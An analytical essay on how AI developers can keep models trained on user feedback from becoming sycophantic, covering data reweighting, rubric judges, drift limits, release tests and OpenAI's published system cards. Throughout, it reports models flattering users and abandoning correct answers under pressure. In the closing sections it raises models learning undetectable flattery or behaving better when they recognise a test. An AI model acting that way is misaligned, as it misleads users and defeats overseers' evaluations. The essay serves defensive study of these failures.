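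Replacing clicks with stated satisfaction corrects a different error. It would have helped Twitter, whose users didn't want the political posts that the ranking algorithm chose for them. But asking users whether they were helped only works if they can tell. People also say they like flattery, and the shoppers in *RLHS* said they were satisfied with an assistant that had misled them.

### Auditing and reweighting the data

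A company that can't collect better feedback can correct the feedback it has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose sorting preference data by whether the user's claim was valid, checking which answers people preferred in each group, and reweighting the comparisons so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. They haven't trained a model on reweighted data.

Suppose 600 raters chose the answer that agreed with a false claim and 400 chose the answer that corrected it. If the company counts each choice of the correction 1.5 times, the totals are 600 and 600, and the reward gap falls from 0.405 to zero. In general, counting those choices k times lowers the gap by ln k, and ln 1.5 is 0.405. Reweighting therefore has the same effect as the agreement penalty in this example.

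When a company corrects its feedback data before training a reward model on it, the software that identifies agreement grades a fixed set of old answers, so the main model can't adapt its answers to escape detection during that step. But the reward model can still make mistakes about new answers, and the main model can learn to exploit them.

Reweighting works less well if the reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones. For example, a dataset might contain 800 comparisons in which the user was right and 75% of raters preferred agreement, and 200 in which the user was wrong and only 45% did. Most raters preferred correction when the user was wrong, but 69% preferred agreement in the pooled data. A reward model that ignores whether the claim is true will therefore favour agreement by 0.80 even when the user is wrong.

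Giving both groups equal influence only reduces the gap to 0.405. To bring it to zero, the company would have to count each comparison with a false claim 20 times, which would magnify any errors in those 200 comparisons. This weighting would also remove the reward for agreeing with users who are right. A reward model that can check claims would help more than any choice of weights.

The audit also depends on a grader, and the three that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried often disagreed. Many claims aren't clearly valid or invalid, especially those about relationships and personal plans. Some harmful patterns also don't look like sycophancy, which is why removing suspicious examples from OLMo 3's preference data had little effect.

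The audit should cover more than user feedback. Yang and colleagues warn that defences aimed only at preference training may be insufficient, since much of the sycophancy they measured was present before that stage. They recommend curating data throughout training, which would include the example answers that models learn from earlier.

Adding new training data is another option, but its benefits may be narrow. Papadatos and Freedman report that Wei and colleagues trained four models on artificial questions whose correct answers didn't depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on questions about language research, the subject the training data came from, but the improvement didn't carry over to questions about politics and philosophy.

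### Written principles and AI judges

A company can avoid relying on its users' tastes by having a language model score answers against written principles. Shapira and colleagues say their results support such methods, because explicit rules needn't inherit the biases of human raters.

But the rules can introduce the same bias. In the Meta experiment, rubrics for values such as social harmony increased inappropriate agreement. The prompt that generated them did not refer to sycophancy, yet the rubric for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". A company could write such a rubric without meaning to encourage flattery, since most people would consider supportiveness a good quality in an assistant.

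An AI judge also concentrates influence. If 10,000 users each rate an answer once, each has one ten-thousandth of the influence on its average rating, but a single judge scores every answer, so no other ratings dilute its biases. The company also loses information that only users have. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a judge may lack evidence that a program failed to run or a recommended restaurant had closed.

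Another approach uses neither human ratings nor a rubric. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, adapted the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a method that Prelec published in 2004 for encouraging honest answers when nobody can check them. The model receives a true-or-false question along with the user's opinion, and writes a group of answers. Each answer also predicts what share of the group will say "true". The reward has two parts:

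- An *information score* of ln(actual share / predicted share) for the option that the answer chose, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the group's predictions. The score is positive if the option turns out to be more common than the group predicted.
- A *prediction score*, which is higher the closer the answer's own prediction comes to the actual shares.

Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true. Six out of ten answers call it false, although all ten came with a prediction that only 45% would. Those six get an information score of ln(0.60 / 0.45), or +0.29, and the four that agree with the user get ln(0.40 / 0.55), or −0.32. The training system computes these scores without looking up the correct answer. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about how the model forms its answers, an honest answer gets a higher reward on average than a sycophantic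 one if the group is large enough.

On their true-or-false benchmark, the share of answers the model changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on correct answers achieved comparable results with considerably less computing. The new method's reduction in changed answers disappeared when the researchers removed the prediction score.

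This reward uses no ratings, so user bias can't enter through them. But it encourages the model to report its beliefs, which may be wrong. If the model learned a common mistake from its training text, honest reporting will confirm the mistake for every user who shares it. The published test also covers only questions with two possible answers, so it doesn't show how to reward an honest opinion about a business plan.

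### Approval shared by groups that usually disagree

Community Notes, the system that adds reader-written notes to posts on X, doesn't publish a note simply because most raters like it. People with different points of view have to find it helpful. The system estimates this by treating each rating as the sum of four parts:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

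The model learns the viewpoints from past ratings. A note gets a high helpfulness score when people on both sides like it, but not when only one side does, because the viewpoint term then accounts for their approval.

A company could apply the same idea to an AI assistant and reward only what users with different viewpoints both approve of. A simple version takes each group's average rating and uses the lower one. Suppose 10,000 users, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, rate a flattering answer +1 or −1, and 60% of them like it:

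| How the preference is spread | Left-leaning average | Right-leaning average | Overall average | Reward (lower of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of each group like it | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 90% of the left and 30% of the right like it | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

The rule blocks the answer only when the groups disagree about it. If flattery appeals equally to both groups, the rule approves it. The full formula would too, because viewpoint explains none of the approval. This case seems more likely, because Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked on people regardless of age, personality and attitude to AI. Dividing users by any of these would therefore probably not produce a group that objects.

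The rule could work if the company knew of a group that dislikes flattery, such as professional editors who rate comments on writing. But the company would then be relying on the editors' judgement, and it could ask them directly.

Thousands of people can rate the same note on X, but usually only one person sees an assistant's answer. If the company instead groups answers by type, "agrees with the user's politics" will win approval from both left-leaning and right-leaning users, because each side sees answers that agree with it. To avoid this, the company would have to show people's conversations to strangers with different views, which raises privacy problems. Those strangers would probably reject political flattery aimed at the other side. For praise of somebody's cover letter, the strangers' politics would hardly matter, and most of the benefit would come from asking people who hadn't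 written the letter.

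## Defences that limit the update and check the release

A company can also limit how far updates move the model, and test each new version before and after release. Unlike corrections to the feedback, these tests can catch sycophancy whether it came from ratings, example answers, memory or a system prompt.

### Keeping the model close to a fixed reference

Training often already limits how much a model changes. The objective that Shapira and colleagues analyse includes a penalty that grows with the model's distance from its starting policy. The penalty prevents long-term drift only if the starting policy stays the same across updates. If every update measures distance from the previous release, the penalty resets to zero each time.

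The table shows how often the model in the earlier example agrees with false claims after several updates. The model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, users prefer agreement by 60 to 40, and the optimisation pressure is β = 1.

| Update | Distance measured from the previous release | Distance measured from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 3 | 59% | 39% |
| 5 | 76% | 39% |
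| 10 | 96% | 39% |

With a fixed reference, every update has the same target, which is the original model's probabilities multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled. The rate can still rise if the company increases β or users' preference gets stronger, but it no longer depends on the number of updates.

The same is true of a limit on behaviour. Suppose a company lets each release score up to 2 percentage points higher than the last one on a sycophancy test. If the original model scores 10%, the tenth release can score 30%, even though each review approved only a small change. If the company instead applies the 2-point limit relative to the original model, no approved release can score above 12%.

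Meta's rule for its AI characters is to aim for a version whose answers the reward model prefers to the previous version's about 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a lead of 0.405 in reward score. Eight such leads add up to 3.24, so the reward model would prefer the eighth version's answers to the original's about 96% of the time. Meta's reward models may change between versions, so the leads may not add up exactly, but the rule doesn't limit the total lead because it compares each version only with the previous one.

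A *drift budget* is a limit on the total change that a company allows over many updates. To track it, the company has to compare the newest model directly with the original, because the distances between successive releases can add up to much less than the total change. In the middle column of the table, no single update has a Kullback–Leibler distance above 0.021, and the ten distances add up to about 0.13. But the distance from the original model to the tenth release is about 1.0, more than seven times as much.

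Frequent updates make this more important. Cursor releases new versions of Composer as often as every five hours, which could mean 1,750 versions a year. An allowance of 0.01 points per release would then permit 17.5 points of drift a year, and no practical test can detect a change of 0.01 points.

A fixed reference can also become too lenient. GPT-4o scored 0.145 on OpenAI's sycophancy test and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the model. If GPT-4o remained the reference, a later model could be nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5 on this test and still pass. The company should lower the maximum allowed score whenever a release scores lower, and never raise it.

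### What a distance limit can't tell

A distance limit blocks a large improvement in honesty as readily as a large increase in flattery. If the limit is 0.021, the rate at which a model agrees with false claims can rise from 30% to almost 40% or fall to about 21%.

Distance is also an average over all conversations, so harm to a small group, such as the susceptible 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, may barely change it. Suppose a model's rate of agreement rose from 30% to 96% with 2% of its users and stayed the same with everyone else. The distance would be 1.0 for the 2% and 0 for everyone else, so the average would be 0.02, which is within the limit.

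In a real model, the distance includes every difference in wording. New formatting could reach the limit without harming anyone, while changing "no" to "yes" in a few answers would add very little distance. A limit tight enough to prevent sycophancy might also block useful skills. OpenAI faced this trade-off when it kept the March version of GPT-4o for its skills, despite its flattery.

Tests of behaviour avoid these problems if they cover the right kinds of conversation. They also work when a company replaces its model with one trained separately, where the distance between the two models' probabilities would be a poor measure of sycophancy.

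### A sycophancy test that can stop a launch

A test can block launches reliably only if the company decides in advance what score is too high and what to do when the result is uncertain.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) illustrates the problem through a related test of *emotional reliance*, which means unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI measures the share of the model's responses that break company policy in long conversations with simulated users. That share rose from 0.5% for the previous model to 3.7%, but OpenAI reports that the increase was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

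That isn't evidence that the two models were equally safe. An increase this large would have been significant with roughly 150 independent responses from each model, so the test probably contained less information than that. Responses from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so even a large number of them may give a company little information.

If a release passes whenever the test finds no significant increase in sycophancy, a smaller test makes it easier to pass. A better rule requires the company to show that the increase is below a set limit. When about 10% of answers are sycophantic, estimating the difference between two models to within 1 point takes about 7,000 independent answers from each. With a limit of 2 points, a release would pass if its measured rate was less than 1 point above the reference model's. A company with hundreds of millions of users can run a test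 of this size.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the ChatGPT models released that August, gives emotional reliance results for several successive versions. The table converts these results into the share of responses that broke the policy.

| Version | Broke the policy | Compared with GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.3% | |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 3.5% | +2.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.2% | −0.1 |
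| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 1.1% | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 3.9% | +2.6 |

If OpenAI had chosen GPT-5.3 Instant as a fixed reference and allowed an increase of up to 2 points, both GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed. OpenAI released both because it compared each with the model it replaced and found no significant difference on this test. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so these figures are much higher than the rates in ordinary use.

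GPT-5.3 Instant fails 1.3% of the time here but 0.5% of the time in the card from May. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards. A company that wants a fixed reference therefore has to keep the old model and retest it alongside each new one, rather than rely on its old score.

### Why an A/B test can repeat the bias

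Suppose 60% of mistaken users approve of an answer that agrees with them, and 40% approve of one that corrects them. A model that agrees 30% of the time gets approval from 46% of these users. If training raises agreement to 39%, approval rises to about 48%, and at 96% agreement it reaches 59%, so every update passes the A/B test.

A release test based on user approval is a poor second check on a model that the company trained on the same kind of approval. Two independent checks that each miss one harmful update in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but if both rely on the same users' tastes, they may still miss one in ten.

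xAI's release of its Grok 4.1 model is a possible example. The Decoder reports that during a two-week silent rollout, users chose the new version over the old one in 64.78% of comparisons. The same article reports that the model's higher empathy may have come with more sycophancy. A preference test can't distinguish users who liked the better answers from users who liked the flattery.

The company can keep the A/B test and change how it scores the answers. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes software that checked the model's reasoning for deception on pre-release A/B traffic. It flagged 1.6% of the traffic, a figure that didn't depend on whether users were pleased. Similar software could check for sycophancy, although it would have its own blind spots.

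Small tests are also bad at detecting rare harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that its live measurements of sensitive conversations have wide error bars, because bad responses are very rare and the tests are fairly small. If one in 10,000 of the old model's responses is harmful, a test with 100,000 responses from each model will find about ten from the old one. If the new model produces harmful responses 50% more often, the test will find about fifteen from it, and a difference of five could easily be chance.

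After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when it collects and uses feedback. Like other delayed feedback, this would catch advice that turns out badly but not beliefs that users never learn are false. Long-term satisfaction may also reflect attachment to the product.

The company could instead measure how satisfied people are with their lives. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people with a flattering assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social life. A trial with about 400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. But two successive releases will usually differ much less than a flattering assistant and a neutral one do. If the effect were a tenth as large, the trial would need about 40,000 people in each group.

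### Testers, staged release and rollback

OpenAI's expert testers felt something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but the company had no rule for weighing a feeling against favourable numbers. A blind comparison would help. Twenty testers could each talk to the new model and the reference without knowing which was which, then say which one flattered them more. If the models were equally flattering, there would be about a 2% chance that fifteen or more testers picked the new one. The question has to mention flattery because testers who aren't looking for it may report only an odd tone.

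OpenAI also promised an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches, so that interested users could give feedback. These volunteers are probably keener on the product than most people, so they may be good at finding faults, but their experience may not match everyone else's.

Companies can test a new model on realistic conversations without letting users talk to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model rewrite the last answer. Software then labels the results. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

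For sycophancy, the method is also limited because it replaces only one answer. It can't show how a user would have reacted or whether mutual encouragement would have built up over the next twenty messages.

A *staged rollout* gives the new version to a small share of users first and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI took about a day to roll out the April update to everyone. If it had started with 1% of its 500 million weekly users, about 5 million people would have had the flattering model. But if one user in 10,000 complained, OpenAI would have received only 500 complaints in the first stage, instead of 50,000 from a full release. The company therefore can't rely on a public outcry during the first stage and has to look for problems itself.

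After launch, monitoring should lead to action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors the model's tool use inside the company and alerts people who can stop the work. It is designed for dangerous actions, but a company could monitor flattery in the same way, by scoring a sample of live answers every day and alerting staff if the flattery rate exceeds the fixed ceiling.

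*Rollback* means restoring an earlier version. OpenAI did this gradually in April 2025 to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Rollback works only if the earlier version is still ready to run, and it can't remove flattery that the earlier version already had. It also gets harder once people have had time to get used to the newer version, as the protests over the removal of GPT-4o showed, so slow drift is the hardest to reverse.

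### What OpenAI promised and what it has published since

In May 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to explain the known limitations of small updates.

GPT-5, released that August, was the first major test. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. This resembles the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose. The results were:

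| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5 main model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5 thinking model | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI calls these measurements preliminary.

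GPT-5 also had a new component that learned from users, a *router* that decided which model answered each request. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included users' preferences and when they switched models. The router could do little harm on the published test, because any mixture of the two models would score between 0.040 and 0.052. But if one model had been much more flattering than the other, the router could have learned to choose it more often without any change to either model.

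These results are the best public evidence that OpenAI delivered on its promise, but the company measured them itself. It doesn't say whether it used the same software to score the tests and the training answers. If it did, the model could have learned flattery that the software misses, and both measurements would have looked better than they should.

*GPT-5s Are Alive*, an outside review of the release, makes a similar criticism. It accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, because the earlier kind was so extreme. But it warns that, in the long term, training against the visible behaviour could teach the model to flatter people without their noticing, which would be more dangerous. The independent comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* partly supports OpenAI's account.

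OpenAI then changed what it reported. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests of emotional reliance and mental health. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and says it reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. These tests appear in later cards, but the sycophancy score doesn't appear in any of the six listed here, from November 2025 to August 2026:

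| Card | Separate sycophancy result | Emotional reliance compared with the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | None | Slightly worse |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | None | Better |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | None | About the same |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | None | About the same |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | None | Worse, not statistically significant |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | None | Worse, not statistically significant |

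The March entry in this table relies on figures in the May card. OpenAI may still run sycophancy tests internally, but people outside the company can't use these cards to check whether GPT-5's improvement lasted. Measuring emotional reliance is no substitute for measuring sycophancy, because a model could praise a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 scored slightly worse than its predecessor, and GPT-5.2 then scored better. GPT-5.5 Instant scored worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, and the May update reversed the decline. Some of these changes may be noise. If the declines are real, users had the worse model each time until OpenAI fixed it.

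OpenAI described GPT-5.1 as more conversational, and people outside the company also noticed a change in tone. *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* criticises the model for flattering users but welcomes the new controls that let them adjust its style.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests with simulated users whose messages depend on what the model has just said. Earlier tests used fixed conversations, which can't show a user and a model encouraging each other. Simulated users would also suit tests for sycophancy, since much of it builds up during a conversation.

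OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 after its tests gave conflicting results. The model did significantly worse than its predecessor on the simulated self-harm conversations, where the share of responses that broke the policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI noted that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during live tests.

This case differs from April 2025 because the live tests looked for harmful responses rather than measuring whether users were happy, and the offline conversations were deliberately difficult. Still, OpenAI had warned with GPT-5.1 that live tests of rare harms have wide error bars, so finding no increase was weak evidence against a significant result. OpenAI didn't publish a score at which the offline test would have stopped the launch.

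OpenAI has kept some promises more clearly. Its system cards disclose regressions, including embarrassing ones. OpenAI says nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real use cases before GPT-5.5's release, though this isn't quite the public alpha phase it proposed. The cards' descriptions of training data don't mention extra weight for long-term satisfaction.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began requiring the model to pass alignment tests before employees can use it internally. This is a stronger check than a test before public release, but OpenAI added it because Astra can carry out cyberattacks, not because of flattery. The card also reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance for users under 18.

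### Other companies and outside tests

According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of AI companies' claims, Anthropic reports that its Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 on a test set called Petri. OpenAI reports a similar reduction for GPT-5, but the two companies used different tests and starting models. A 75% reduction from a high rate can still leave more sycophancy than a 50% reduction from a low one.

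For Google's models, there are figures from an outside benchmark. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* (2026) lists these sycophancy rates from April 2026:

| Model | Developer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 47 |
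| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 34 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 16 |

Wizwand collects benchmark results from elsewhere, so this is second-hand. If the rates are percentages of 100 test items, as the title suggests, each could be off by up to 10 points either way. Even so, GPT-4o does much better here than GPT-5.2, the opposite of what we would expect from OpenAI's own tests. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it in February 2026.

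The contradiction may come from how each test defines sycophancy. A model can stop praising people's ideas and still give up a correct answer when they object. A single score therefore doesn't show that a model is not sycophantic, and a company should state which behaviours its test covers.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* describes a small, informal test that suggests where current models remain weak. A journalist tried five ways to make ChatGPT agree. ChatGPT corrected the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, even after the journalist claimed to have researched neuroscience. It also advised against leaving a secure job to build an app with no funding, plan or technical skills.

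ChatGPT was more accommodating on opinions. It agreed only in part when the journalist said that social media makes people happier, but it answered "Broadly, yes" when the journalist took the opposite view in a new conversation. When the journalist asked it to judge their intelligence from one conversation, it guessed "clearly above average" and gave reasons, though it admitted that it couldn't infer an IQ.

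Five prompts prove little, but the result fits the theory, which predicts more flattery where no accuracy signal can check the answer.

### The safety argument a developer would need

A developer that trains on user feedback should defend two separate claims:

1. No single source can move the model by more than a stated amount.
2. The combined effect of all feedback keeps the model within stated behavioural bounds.

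Evidence that no single user had much influence on an update doesn't show that the update is free of sycophancy, or vice versa. OpenAI could probably have shown the first for its April 2025 update, which flattered people anyway. Hillel and colleagues showed that one user can plant a false fact in a model, and a model altered this way could still pass every sycophancy test.

To support the claim about single sources, the developer needs to define a source and estimate how many accounts one person can control. It also has to show that the limit covers every route by which a user affects the product, including written comments, return visits and any router that learns from preferences. The bound should also apply to the model's behaviour, because training can magnify a small change in the ratings.

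Suppose 250 people rate the answers to one kind of question, and opinion is evenly split. If one person switches sides, the split becomes 126 to 124, and the reward gap rises from zero to 0.016. At β = 10, a model that started out agreeing with false claims 30% of the time would then agree 33.5% of the time. With 10,000 raters, the same switch would raise the rate to only 30.1%. The developer therefore has to calculate the bound for the smallest group whose conversations the model can recognise, not for the whole user base.

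It should then check the calculation by training two copies of the model, one of which includes the most damaging data that a single account could submit under the limit. If their behaviour differs by more than the stated amount, the claim is false. Other things can also void it:

- One person controls more accounts than the developer assumed.
- The developer adds a feedback signal that bypasses the limit.
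- It raises β or the weight on user feedback after calculating the bound.
- It applies the limit to each update separately, so that a person who contributes to fifty updates gets fifty allowances.

Before training, the developer has to state bounds for the claim about combined feedback. One bound might be that the model agrees with false claims at most 2 percentage points more often than a fixed reference, with separate bounds for relationship advice, health and comments on people's work. The tests need enough conversations to show that each increase is below its bound. They should include vulnerable users, and their scoring should not depend on users' approval or on the software that supplied the training reward.

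The developer should also train a copy without user feedback. Comparing it with the released model shows how much the feedback changed the model, while comparing the released model with the fixed reference shows whether the total change is acceptable. Both comparisons are necessary because feedback might add only 1 point of sycophancy to a model that has already gained 10 points from training on example answers.

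Offline tests alone can't establish the claim. In the card for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It also discusses how models reason about the way they will be graded. A model that recognises a sycophancy test could behave better on it than with real users. The developer therefore needs live measurements, a score that triggers a rollback, and an earlier version ready to run.

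Any of the following would void the claim:

- The developer trains the model against the test, or against software with the same blind spots.
- The model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
- A change to the system prompt, memory or router reaches users without passing through the same checks.
- The reference moves upwards with each release.
- The people who use the product, or what they use it for, change substantially. OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that deeply personal advice had become far more common in ChatGPT within a year and hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work.
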